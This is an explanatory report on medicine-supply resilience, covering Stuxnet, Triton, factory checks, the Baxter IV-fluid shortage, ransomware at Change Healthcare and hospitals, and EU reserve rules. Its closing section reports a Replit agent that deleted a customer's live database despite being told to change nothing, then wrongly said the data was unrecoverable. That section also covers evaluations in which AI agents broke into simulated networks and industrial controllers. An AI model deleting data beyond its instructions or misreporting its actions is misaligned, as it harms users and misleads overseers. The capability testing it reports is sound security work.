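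An earlier version of Stuxnet tried to damage the centrifuges with gas pressure. It cut the plant's own control program off from the real sensors and valves (Langner, 2013, *To Kill a Centrifuge*). It also took over the monitoring so that the plant would seem to operators to be working normally, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1*. The operators would have needed an instrument outside the infected system to find out that something was wrong.

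Iran's centrifuges were unreliable, which also helped to hide the attack. Up to 10 per cent broke each year in normal use, and the plant could keep running while staff replaced them.

Estimates of Stuxnet's damage range from almost nothing to a two-year delay. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said his staff had found the malware before it did any harm. Iran's president admitted to problems with a "limited number" of centrifuges. Using international inspectors' reports, Albright and colleagues found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. At the normal rate, about 870 would have broken in a year. The loss was unusually large for a few months, but badly made parts could explain some of it.

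The same institute was more confident the following year, when it attributed the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges to Stuxnet and noted that Iran had switched off many more (Institute for Science and International Security, 2011). According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the institute thought the attack had delayed the plant's expansion. But the institute also reported, as quoted in Iran Times, that the attack had not slowed the growth of Iran's stock of enriched uranium. At the upper end, Lewis (2020) cites a claim that the operation set the country back by a year and a half to two years.

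The best-supported estimate of Stuxnet's damage is about 1,000 centrifuges, but it is an inference. Langner points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's troubles in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. The claim of a two-year setback is hard to reconcile with the rise in enriched-uranium production during the same winter, unless the setback was to an expansion that Iran would otherwise have completed.

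Separate safety systems may have limited the damage. When a centrifuge malfunctions, the plant can quickly empty the gas out of it to keep it from breaking. The security company Symantec found nothing in Stuxnet's code that would have blocked this, but it is unclear whether emptying the gas saved any machines.

### Triton and the safety controller

Many dangerous industrial plants have two sets of controllers. One set runs the process. The other set, called safety controllers, monitors values such as pressure and temperature, and steps in only to shut the process down if a value passes a fixed limit. This works only if the safety controllers are separate from the equipment that runs the process, so that one fault can't disable both.

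In 2017, an intruder reached a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers at an industrial plant, and tried to reprogram the controllers with malware called Triton. Some of the controllers went into a safe state and automatically shut down the process, which led the owner to investigate, according to a report by the security firm FireEye quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017). *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON*, from the security company Trend Micro, identifies the site as a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

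Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the controllers shut down the process when a check comparing the program code in their redundant units failed. Such a check looks for differences between copies, so it can't detect a mistake that is the same in every copy, like the faulty logic in the London data centre's generator controllers.

A disabled safety controller does no harm until something else goes wrong, so if Triton had worked, the plant might have run normally for months without protection. The intruder already had access to the main control system and could have shut the plant down from there, but went on to the safety system. According to eWeek, FireEye took this as a sign that the intruder aimed to cause physical damage. That inference is reasonable, but CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)* mentions the possibility that the intruder might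 also have been developing a capability for later use.

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *TRITON attack. Comment by Kaspersky Lab ICS CERT expert* (2017) noted soon afterwards that the attack did no serious harm. The plant lost some production and its owner learned of the intruder. An automatic stop can do more harm at a medicine plant, because it can kill a tank of living cells as well as keep a doubtful product from patients. A plant that wants both safety and steady supply has to decide in advance which faults justify a stop and which only need an alarm.

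### A wrong mixing temperature

Suppose a factory mixes a protein medicine at 20 °C. After a software update, the controller subtracts 15 degrees from every sensor reading. It therefore warms the tank until the sensor measures 35 °C, while the operators' screen shows 20 °C. Heat can damage proteins, but the liquid may still look normal.

The company has several checks, and how useful each one is depends on where it gets its information. The checks also work differently if the software measures correctly but someone has entered 35 °C in the recipe, by mistake or on purpose.

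| Check | The software misreads the temperature | The recipe contains the wrong temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on the operators' screen | Fails, because it uses the same reading | Fails if its limits come from the same recipe |
| Second person who reads the screen | Fails | Works if that person has the approved recipe |
| Separate sensor with its own recorder | Works if someone compares the readings | Works if someone set its limits separately |
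| Laboratory tests | Work if they measure what the heat changed | Work if they measure what the heat changed |
| Review of the batch record | Fails if the record holds only the controller's reading | Works if reviewers compare it with the approved recipe |

The second person and the batch review look like two additional safeguards, but with a misread temperature they depend on the same number as the screen. Suppose that the second person, the reviewer and the laboratory would each miss one faulty batch in ten. If they were independent, all three would miss

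0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one faulty batch in a thousand. If the first two use the wrong reading, they miss every faulty batch and only the laboratory counts. Then one in ten gets through, 100 times as many.

A second sensor helps only if its signal takes a different route from the first sensor's. If both feed the same controller, an update may subtract 15 degrees from both readings, and they will still agree. A cheap thermometer that an operator dips into the tank could be more useful than an expensive second probe connected to the same controller.

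Laboratory tests are probably the best protection here. The whole tank was too warm, so every vial has the same defect and testing one is enough to reveal it, whereas tests can easily miss one contaminated vial in a thousand. The laboratory also measures the medicine itself rather than the conditions in which the plant made it. Its instruments normally have their own software, although the results may be stored in a database that the factory also uses.

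But the laboratory can only find what it tests for. An ordinary strength test should show if the heat destroyed a fifth of the active ingredient, but a batch that was still within its limits might pass even if it would lose strength faster in storage. Manufacturers keep samples and retest some of them over time, but patients may have used many of the vials by then, and the company would have to recall the rest.

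A hardware cutoff might not catch a moderate error in a recipe. It worked in the Therac-20 because there was a clear line between a safe beam and a deadly one. A cutoff on the tank might disconnect the heater only at 60 °C, to protect the staff and the equipment, so it would not trigger at 35 °C. To catch such an error, somebody at the plant has to compare an independent measurement with the approved value.

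The fault can interrupt supply even if no patient receives a bad vial. If the plant makes a batch every two days and test results take three weeks, about ten more batches will have gone through the same tank before anyone knows. The company can't sell them until it has investigated, and it may have to discard them all. A crash during mixing would have ruined only one batch. A quick temperature check by hand after every software update would therefore protect the supply as well as the patients.

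### How much a saboteur has to know

Stuxnet's creators knew Natanz very well. Their code contained a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, almost exactly the normal value for Iran's centrifuges. If Natanz was the target, they also knew what equipment controlled the motors, something even the international inspectors didn't know, according to Albright and colleagues. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) adds that hiding the attack was expensive and that the attackers needed a working mock-up to test it.

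The political scientist Jon Lindsay concludes that this complexity makes such attacks harder and defence more feasible than people generally assume. Langner partly disagrees. He accepts that Stuxnet fitted only one plant, but argues that attackers could adapt its general methods to others without the resources of a state.

Both arguments are plausible, because they apply to different kinds of sabotage. The refrigeration attacks of 2026 needed little knowledge of each site, since almost any chilled food spoils at 50 °C, and nobody tried to hide the result for long. An attacker who only wants to stop a medicine plant could likewise manage with little knowledge or concealment. To get a harmful batch to patients, the attacker would have to understand the process and get past sensors, laboratory tests and reviewers that may share no software. An employee might know enough about one product at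 one site, but much of that knowledge would be useless at a rival's plant with different equipment and tests.

Independent checks can also expose a carefully planned attack. The group behind Triton had learned enough about a proprietary safety system to write malware for it, but a routine comparison between redundant units revealed the attack. Such checks may not work every time. Trend Micro reported that FireEye later found the same group in a second industrial facility.

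## From interrupted supply to harm: Baxter and Change Healthcare

A factory or a computer network can stop for weeks without harming patients if stocks, other suppliers or other treatments fill the gap. In two American cases in 2024, they filled only part of it. In September, a hurricane flooded a plant that made about 60 per cent of the country's intravenous (IV) fluids, the salt or sugar solutions that hospitals drip into patients' veins. The plant's owner, the medical supplier Baxter, had to ration the fluids. The other case began in February, when a ransomware attack hit Change Healthcare, a company that passes messages between pharmacies, hospitals and insurers. Pharmacies then struggled to dispense medicines they had in stock.

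### Four months to restore a flooded plant

Software played no part in the Baxter shortage, so it is a useful guide to how long a purely physical loss takes to replace. Hurricane Helene flooded the North Cove plant in North Carolina in late September and washed away the only bridge to the site, according to Health Exec's *Baxter producing IV solutions ahead of schedule at Asheville-area site*.

Baxter restarted the plant's ten production lines in stages. The dates below come from Baxter's announcements, as reported in the American Hospital Association's *Baxter restarts busiest IV solutions manufacturing line* and *Baxter announces updated IV solutions production timeline* (2024), MedPage Today's *IV Fluid Shortage Likely to Extend Into Early 2025*, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Baxter IV plant restores pre-hurricane production*.

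| Date | State of the plant |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | Busiest line restarted; it normally makes nearly 25% of the site's output |
| 7 November | Two lines running, which normally make about half of the output and 85% of the one-litre bags |
| Late November | Earliest date for shipping the new bags |
| 19 December | Eight lines running, with about 85% of the earlier capacity |
| 28 January 2025 | All ten lines running at full capacity |

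The plant therefore needed about two months to ship anything new and four months to restore full output. West, whose buildings were undamaged, had all its sites running again within 16 days of finding intruders in its network.

Full output didn't end the shortage either, because Baxter had to rebuild its stocks. Baxter (2025) said in an update of 17 February that it was still limiting orders of key products.

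Other manufacturers couldn't make up the difference. Shortages continued even though Baxter imported fluids from its plants in Canada and overseas, the US medicines regulator allowed temporary imports, and the government used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it wartime powers over industry, to increase domestic production.

Baxter rationed its supply by allocation, so each customer could buy only a set share of its usual order. In October, Baxter raised the share for direct customers from 40 to 60 per cent for the fluids in highest demand, according to ASHE, an association of hospital engineers. Baxter also approved more than 200 exceptions for newborns and children.

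### How hospitals managed with less

*The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage* (Gorgens, Alshadad and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 54 per cent of health care providers had enough IV fluid for ten days or less, and 17 per cent were starting to cancel non-urgent procedures.

Gorgens and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to about 200 experts in critical care, but only 17 replied. Before the shortage, none of their hospitals had less than three days' supply, and two had more than 30 days'. During the shortage, two hospitals fell below three days, but none ran out. Eleven limited which patients could receive fluids, and five cancelled non-urgent operations, but none cancelled urgent ones. About half had a backup supplier, but none got enough from that supplier to end its shortage. A sample of 17 is too small to represent the country, and experts who volunteer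 for a disaster task force may work at better-prepared hospitals.

The hospitals in the survey reduced their use of IV fluids by an average of 40 per cent. Staff gave patients drinks instead of a drip, switched medicines from injections to tablets, or injected a medicine directly rather than diluting it in a bag. *Returning to the Basics* reports that pharmacists at the University of Florida asked doctors to keep IV fluids for emergencies and for patients who couldn't take fluids by mouth.

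The best measurements of what this did to patients come from one large hospital in Utah. *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage* (Johnson, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,164 admissions in the three months before the hospital began saving fluids with 7,683 in the three months after. After adjusting for age, illness and other differences, the study found that fluid use had fallen from 5.5 to 3.5 bags per admission. Patients also went home about half a day earlier.

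Kidney injuries became slightly more common. Before any adjustment, 11 per cent of patients had one in the first period and 12 per cent in the second. Severe kidney injuries, dialysis and deaths did not increase significantly. The odds of dying in hospital in the second period were 0.97 times those in the first (95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.20). The study therefore can't rule out a rise of up to about a fifth in these odds, but a much larger one is unlikely.

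A before-and-after comparison at one hospital can't separate the effects of the shortage from those of everything else that changed that autumn. This hospital was also unusually well prepared, because its staff had tracked national drug shortages since 2001 and helped write the guidelines for this shortage. They mainly cut routine fluids and did not restrict emergency treatment.

Such savings are harder to make when patients need nearly all the fluid they receive. *Post-hurricane fluid conservation measures fail to reduce IV fluid use* reports this result from several children's intensive care units. People on home peritoneal dialysis, which cleans the blood using a solution that Baxter also makes, can save little fluid either.

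### How long a stock lasts

A simple model shows why the size of a stock and the remaining supply both matter. Suppose that a stock covers S days of normal demand, and that an outage reduces supply to a fraction r of demand. The stock then has to provide the missing 1 − r of each day's demand, so it lasts

S / (1 − r) days.

With S = 60 and r = 0.4, that is

60 / 0.6 = 100 days.

If the outage lasts 120 days, the stock is gone for the last 20. During those days patients lack 60 per cent of what they need, a total shortfall of 20 × 0.6 = 12 days of normal demand.

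These values of r and the outage length are close to those in the Baxter case. Other producers made the remaining 40 per cent of US fluids, and North Cove took about 120 days to return to full output. But the assumed 60 days of stock is much more than most hospitals had. The table instead uses published figures, including Mordor Intelligence's estimate of drug companies' average safety stock and the CDC's target for its stockpile of children's vaccines.

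| Stock | Days of normal demand | How long it lasts at r = 0.4 | Unmet demand in a 120-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV fluids at 54% of providers, at most | 10 | 17 days | 62 days' worth |
| Assumed value | 60 | 100 days | 12 days' worth |
| Average safety stock of drug companies | 75 | 125 days | None |
| CDC target for children's vaccines | About 180 | 300 days | None |

By this calculation, a typical hospital should have run out of fluids in mid-October. The main reason it didn't is probably that demand fell too. If a hospital with ten days' stock reduces its use to 60 per cent of normal and receives 40 per cent, it draws only 20 per cent of a normal day's use from its stock, which then lasts

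10 / (0.6 − 0.4) = 50 days.

When Baxter raised the allocation to 60 per cent, such a hospital would have stopped drawing on its stock. Few medicines allow such a large cut in use; people who take insulin, for example, cannot safely halve their dose during a shortage.

Other things left out of the model make shortages worse. If buyers hoard and order 50 per cent more than they need, the 60-day stock lasts 60 / (1.5 − 0.4), or about 55 days. If a sixth of the stock expires before anyone can use it, the stock lasts 83 days instead of 100.

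An average also doesn't show how unevenly stock is spread. Suppose that half of a country's hospitals have 100 days' stock and the other half have 20. The average is still 60, but the second group runs out after 33 days, while the first could last 167. Unless the hospitals share, some patients go without a medicine that other hospitals still have. In the survey by Gorgens and colleagues, two hospitals asked a neighbour for fluids and three gave some away.

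The model also holds the outage constant, whereas real supply usually recovers in steps, as it did at North Cove. Gradual recovery and imports both make the unmet demand smaller than the table shows.

### Change Healthcare: medicines on the shelf

When an American with health insurance collects a prescription, the pharmacist usually sends the insurer an electronic claim before handing over the medicine. The claim goes through a clearinghouse, a company that connects thousands of pharmacies, doctors and hospitals with many insurers. Within seconds, the insurer's computer reports whether the insurer will pay and how much the patient owes.

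Change Healthcare is a clearinghouse for billing, prescriptions and prior authorisations, according to Fierce Healthcare. A prior authorisation is an insurer's agreement, made before a patient receives an expensive medicine or treatment, to pay for it. Change handled 15 billion transactions a year and one in three patient records.

On 21 February 2024, the Russian ransomware group ALPHV BlackCat encrypted large parts of Change's systems (AHA gives the date and the group in a later account). Factories, wholesalers and pharmacies still had their medicines, but a pharmacist who relied on Change couldn't find out whether a patient's insurance was valid, what to charge the patient, or whether the insurer would pay.

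How much this affected a patient depended largely on the medicine's price. A patient could pay cash for a $10 generic and claim the money back later. Many patients couldn't pay for a medicine that costs $1,000 a month, and a pharmacy that supplied it anyway risked never being paid. Extra stock wouldn't have helped, just as it wouldn't have helped with the late prescriptions during the CrowdStrike outage.

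Paper prescriptions and phone calls could replace some of Change's work, but only slowly. A second clearinghouse was a better fallback for those who already had one. Connecting to another clearinghouse after an attack takes time, and other customers are trying to do the same. According to the AHA, the effects varied with an organisation's cash reserves, backup vendors and dependence on Change.

The AHA sent a survey to all US hospitals, and nearly 1,000 replied between 9 and 12 March, almost three weeks after the attack:

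- 94 per cent reported some financial effect, and more than half called it significant or serious.
- More than 80 per cent said the attack had affected their cash flow. Of these, nearly 60 per cent were losing at least $1 million of revenue a day.
- 74 per cent reported a direct effect on patient care, including delayed authorisations for necessary treatment.

AHA (2024) reported that most hospitals found their workarounds laborious and expensive. Davis Health System did fewer non-urgent operations because it couldn't get prior authorisations in the usual way, according to HealthLeaders.

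The survey shows that the disruption was widespread, but its percentages are probably too high for hospitals as a whole. Hospitals in trouble had more reason to reply, and the association used the results to argue for financial help. An "effect on patient care" can also mean anything from an extra phone call to a missed cancer treatment, and the survey did not count patients who were harmed.

Doctors' practices were still having trouble five weeks after the attack. *Physicians struggle to keep practices afloat after Change cyberattack* reports an informal American Medical Association survey from 26 March to 3 April, in which 36 per cent of respondents said insurers had suspended payments, 32 per cent couldn't submit claims, and 22 per cent couldn't check whether a patient had insurance. Small practices had the most difficulty. A pharmacy or clinic without income can buy medicines only until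 its cash runs out, so a long failure of the payment system could eventually cause medicine shortages too.

### Wholesalers with competitors

Attacks on medicine wholesalers have disrupted patients' supplies less than the companies' size might suggest. An attack in March 2023 disrupted Alliance Healthcare's ordering systems in Spain, and another in October 2024 encrypted part of the systems of AEP, a German wholesaler. In both countries, competing wholesalers filled much of the gap.

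They could do so because pharmacies often have accounts with more than one wholesaler. Pharmacists who couldn't order from AEP in the morning could place the same order elsewhere before the afternoon delivery. Switching clearinghouses is much harder, because the pharmacy's software, the new clearinghouse and the insurers all have to be connected first.

Competitors need enough stock and enough lorries to help. If a wholesaler with a tenth of the market stops, the others have to deliver about 11 per cent more. If a third of deliveries stop, as in England during the CrowdStrike outage, they have to deliver

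1 / (2/3) = 1.5

times as much as usual. Few could do that at a day's notice.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks on hospitals

There is no reliable count of deaths from either the Baxter shortage or the attack on Change. The strongest statistical evidence that losing computer systems can kill patients comes from hospitals whose own systems were attacked.

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) examined ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. Patients who were in hospital when an attack began were more likely to die there than patients who had left in the previous five weeks. This gap could appear without an attack, because people who are still in hospital tend to be sicker. The researchers therefore measured the same gap on the same dates at similar unattacked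 hospitals in the same state but outside the local area, and attributed the difference between the two gaps to the attack.

On average, about 3.7 per cent of patients in the study died in hospital. Neprash and colleagues estimate in their appendix that an attack raised the death rate among patients already admitted by 1.27 percentage points. The standard error is 0.44 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.1. When they used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison, the increase was 1.40 points (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.5 to 2.3). Relative to the average, these are increases of 34 and 38 per cent.

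This is good evidence that attacks cause deaths, but the number is uncertain. The increase would be about 11 per cent at the low end of the first interval and 57 per cent at the high end. Without the two largest attacks, the estimates fall only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, but the first estimate is then no longer clearly different from zero.

In an earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay reported a smaller main estimate, 0.77 points, which fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the extra deaths in hospital may therefore have been among very ill people who would otherwise have died soon after going home.

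*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by Neprash and colleagues that attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. The true total must be higher if attacks also killed younger patients or those with private insurance.

Evidence on neighbouring hospitals, which take in the diverted patients, is mixed. Neprash and colleagues found no detectable increase in deaths there. But Straw and colleagues cite a study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, in which the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 per cent at hospitals near one under attack. Cardiac arrests are rare at any one hospital, so these percentages probably rest on a few dozen patients. Both findings can be true, because a few minutes' delay can kill someone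 in cardiac arrest but makes little difference to most people already on a ward.

Research on WannaCry, the ransomware that hit Britain's National Health Service in May 2017, also gives conflicting results. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day during the attack, but found no difference in deaths. However, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* linked the attack to a mortality index about 7 points higher for the year.

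The attack is unlikely to have caused the second result. On such indices, 100 usually stands for the expected number of deaths, so 7 extra points would mean 7 per cent more deaths over the year. If a single week of disruption caused them all, nearly five times as many patients as usual would have died that week, and Ghafur and colleagues would almost certainly have noticed. It is more likely that hospitals with outdated computers also had other problems.

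Doctors in Utah had a third fewer bags of fluid and saw no significant rise in deaths. A rise as large as the 34 per cent at the attacked hospitals would have been well outside the study's confidence interval. The Utah staff knew what they lacked and could choose which patients would do without. Staff at a hospital hit by ransomware have no time for such choices. They may have medicines in the cupboard, but they can't see a patient's allergies, test results or last dose. The comparison is only suggestive, because the hospitals and patients were different.

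Losing data can also cause a shortage of the product. In 2024, attackers disabled Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals. Without quick tests to match donors and patients, hospitals used more of the blood type that suits almost everyone, and it became scarce nationally. Straw and colleagues note reports of 170 cases of patient harm from cancelled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death.

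### Which missed medicines do harm first

How long a patient can safely wait for a medicine varies from minutes to months. The times below are rough and depend on the dose and the patient's condition.

| Time until a missed dose can do serious harm | Examples |
|---|---|
| Minutes | Oxygen, adrenaline, drugs that keep up blood pressure in intensive care |
| Hours | Blood for heavy bleeding, antibiotics for sepsis, insulin given by a pump |
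| One to a few days | Injected insulin for type 1 diabetes, steroids for people whose adrenal glands have failed, epilepsy medicines, some blood thinners, dialysis solution |
| Weeks or longer | Cholesterol tablets, many routine vaccines |

Patients don't keep the first-row medicines at home, so they depend entirely on hospital or ambulance stock. When a factory floods, that stock rarely runs out overnight, and doctors can reserve what is left for the people who need it most.

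A failure like the one at Change mainly threatens the supply of medicines that patients collect from a pharmacy. Someone with type 1 diabetes who has just run out of insulin may be in danger the next day. An emergency supply for a few days would protect that person at little cost, even if the pharmacist couldn't confirm their insurance until later.

Straw and colleagues found Reddit posts about patients with migraine, chronic pain or mental illness who couldn't get their regular medicines during cyberattacks, and about people with diabetes who lost access to their glucose sensors. Other posts described side effects after a switch to a different medicine. Nobody has verified these accounts, but they concern people outside hospital, whom the mortality studies don't cover.

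### Medicine reserves and the new EU rules

Governments can hold reserves themselves, like the CDC stockpile from which Merck borrowed vaccine in 2017, or require companies to hold them. Since 2021, France has required manufacturers to keep at least two months' stock of medicines it considers especially important, which is about the 60 days assumed in the model. Finland has long required three to ten months' stock, depending on the medicine.

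A national reserve can cause a shortage elsewhere. Suppose that a country uses a tenth of Europe's supply of a medicine and orders its manufacturers to set aside six months' worth. They have to find

0.1 × 180 = 18 days

of the whole continent's supply. If factories are already running at full capacity, that medicine has to come from other countries' deliveries.

The EU's Critical Medicines Act, which covers medicines such as antibiotics, insulin and vaccines, addresses this problem. Each country can still decide whether to require reserves, but one that does must make sure they don't reduce the supply of critical medicines elsewhere in the EU, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС приема закон за критично важните лекарства, ще бори недостига на медикаменти*, a Bulgarian report. Countries must also share information about stocks they could pass on when another country asks for help.

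The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a political agreement on the Act in May 2026. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Critical Medicines Act* explained that both still had to approve it formally. The Parliament approved it on 25 November by 592 votes to 35, with 30 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*. The Act cannot take effect until the Council approves it too.

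Other parts of the Act are meant to make shortages less likely. Public buyers will have to support varied and reliable sources of critical medicines, and companies that build or modernise factories in the EU can get easier access to public money. Five or more countries can buy medicines together. In a long outage, a second factory helps more than a larger stock because it raises r throughout.

Negotiators dropped a proposal that would have forced countries with stock to give some of it to countries without, according to the Greek-language newspaper Elliniki Gnomi. The remaining redistribution mechanism is voluntary. It should work reasonably well when one country runs short and its neighbours have plenty, but if a failure stopped several manufacturers at once, every government would have reason to keep what it had.

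## AI systems that write, run and break into software

People caused most of the bugs and attacks in the earlier cases. AI systems now write a large share of some companies' code, operate some machines and servers, and can break into networks in tests. In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. No medicine plant is known to have been a target, but these plants use the same kinds of computers and controllers, and buy software from companies that may use AI to write it.

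### Code that AI writes

Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from more than a quarter in October 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company accepted into its shared programs in May 2026. Both companies sell AI coding tools and calculated these figures themselves. The percentages are also a poor measure of how much control engineers had. If an engineer specifies a function, rejects two AI attempts and accepts the third, the whole function counts as AI-written. Suppliers of factory software may use AI much less.

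When Google published its 2024 figure, it added that engineers reviewed and accepted the code. How carefully they can review it depends on how much there is to read. A team that wrote 1,000 lines a day and spent ten hours reviewing them would have 36 seconds for each line. If AI raised the output to 5,000 lines and the review time stayed the same, that would fall to about seven seconds.

Automated tests can catch some of what reviewers miss. But if one model writes both a program and its tests, it may misread the specification the same way both times, and the faulty program will pass. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, even programs from different models often shared errors.

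In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 AI models 80 programming tasks, each of which had a secure and an insecure solution. The models chose the insecure one 45 per cent of the time. Veracode, which sells tools that look for such flaws, picked tasks where flaws were likely, so the rate for ordinary code should be lower. The models are older than those that write code today. Human programmers didn't do the same tasks, so the result doesn't show whether AI-written code is less secure than theirs.

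A medicine maker has to show that a computer system works properly, no matter who wrote it. This requirement protects the maker from many bugs that appear in normal use, but less from security holes or bugs triggered by a rare combination of events.

### Advice and direct control

When an AI system recommends a setpoint, an operator decides whether to use it. If the system sends the setpoint straight to the controller, it can change the process before anyone has looked. In 2016, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and staff applied them. By 2018 the system was sending new settings itself every five minutes. The local control system checked each one against safety limits, and operators could take back control at any time.

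In early 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, let an AI system directly control a distillation column at a working chemical plant for 35 days. The plant's owner adopted the system permanently the following year. Like DeepMind's system, it had learned one narrow task. It couldn't write code or follow written instructions, which today's AI agents can do.

The US medicines regulator said in a 2023 discussion paper that several drug makers had already reported using AI methods in process control. Under the EU's draft annex on AI, an agent based on a language model couldn't set a fermentation temperature, but it might still help manage the servers that a drug plant depends on.

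Agents with that kind of access can do damage by mistake. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, which held records on about 1,200 companies, although he had told it to change nothing. It also wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored. Replit then separated test databases from live ones. An agent with the same rights as the administrator account used at Stryker could erase thousands of devices with one wrong command, without breaking into anything.

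It is safer to let the agent inspect a system and have a person make the changes. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had models look for wrong settings in its own cloud systems. This still needs care, because an agent that can read every setting may find passwords that let it do more than read.

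### Break-ins on simulated networks

AISI also builds simulated company networks for agents to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it, while *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives 14 hours for a human expert. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and involves an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the hardest, is an office network with much better security.

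| Simulation | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Models released up to February 2026 | None; at most 3 of 7 steps |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
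| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since a gap that large would appear in about one comparison in four if both versions were equally good.

The longer trend is more convincing. With the same budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59 per cent, so an attacker can make some further progress by paying for more tokens, without any extra skill.

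The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways. The agent starts with access to the network, no one is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange*, which reports a separate set of tests with real web applications and some defensive software, concluded that the leading systems were "not yet reliable autonomous attackers".

Zero Energy, published on 1 December 2026, weakens that conclusion. AISI built it with a security company and did not deliberately leave a way in. The agents got a goal but no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they had to find weaknesses, test their ideas and write their own tools. Each success took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest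 cybersecurity simulation* reports that one further run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

Twelve successes in twelve runs make it very likely that the model would succeed in at least three out of four runs under the same conditions. But those conditions helped the model. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router let the agents reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. Security software was running, but no staff were watching its alerts. The network also had no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

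Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also expected models that anyone can download to reach similar ability during 2027. Developers can't withdraw such models or monitor how people use them.

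### From the office network to the machines

Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure didn't show how skilled it was with industrial equipment. A month later, the newer version completed the whole attack three times.

The consultancy Booz Allen went further by using real equipment. Its isolated laboratory in Virginia imitated a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The AI models met all eight attack goals, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the control equipment. In another, a model took control of the arm and moved it. Booz Allen used two leading models but didn't name them, and a person had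 to approve every use of a security flaw and every physical action, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

The supervisory system already had open connections to 14 devices, including every controller the model had identified. Whoever controlled that system could send commands to the controllers while showing the operators false readings, which would matter a great deal in a medicine plant. Stuxnet's creators needed detailed knowledge of one plant to do something similar.

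Firewalls and network segmentation slowed the models down. One controller rejected a stop command at first, and in one run a setting on another device prevented the models from starting a motor remotely. The models often got around these defences, mostly by using default passwords and the equipment's own commands. A plant that changes its default passwords would therefore be harder to attack than the laboratory was.

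A defended plant differs from these simulations in other ways too. Its staff may disconnect the network when they see strange activity, and a failed attempt may alert them. It may have hardware interlocks that no command can override. An attacker who controls a machine also needs to know how to make it cause a particular kind of harm. In Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), researchers at the security company Kaspersky describe many recent attempts on industrial systems as timid, lazy or clumsy. Malware for Israeli water plants, for example, had an error that made it delete itself before doing anything, and the part meant to raise the chlorine level was unfinished.

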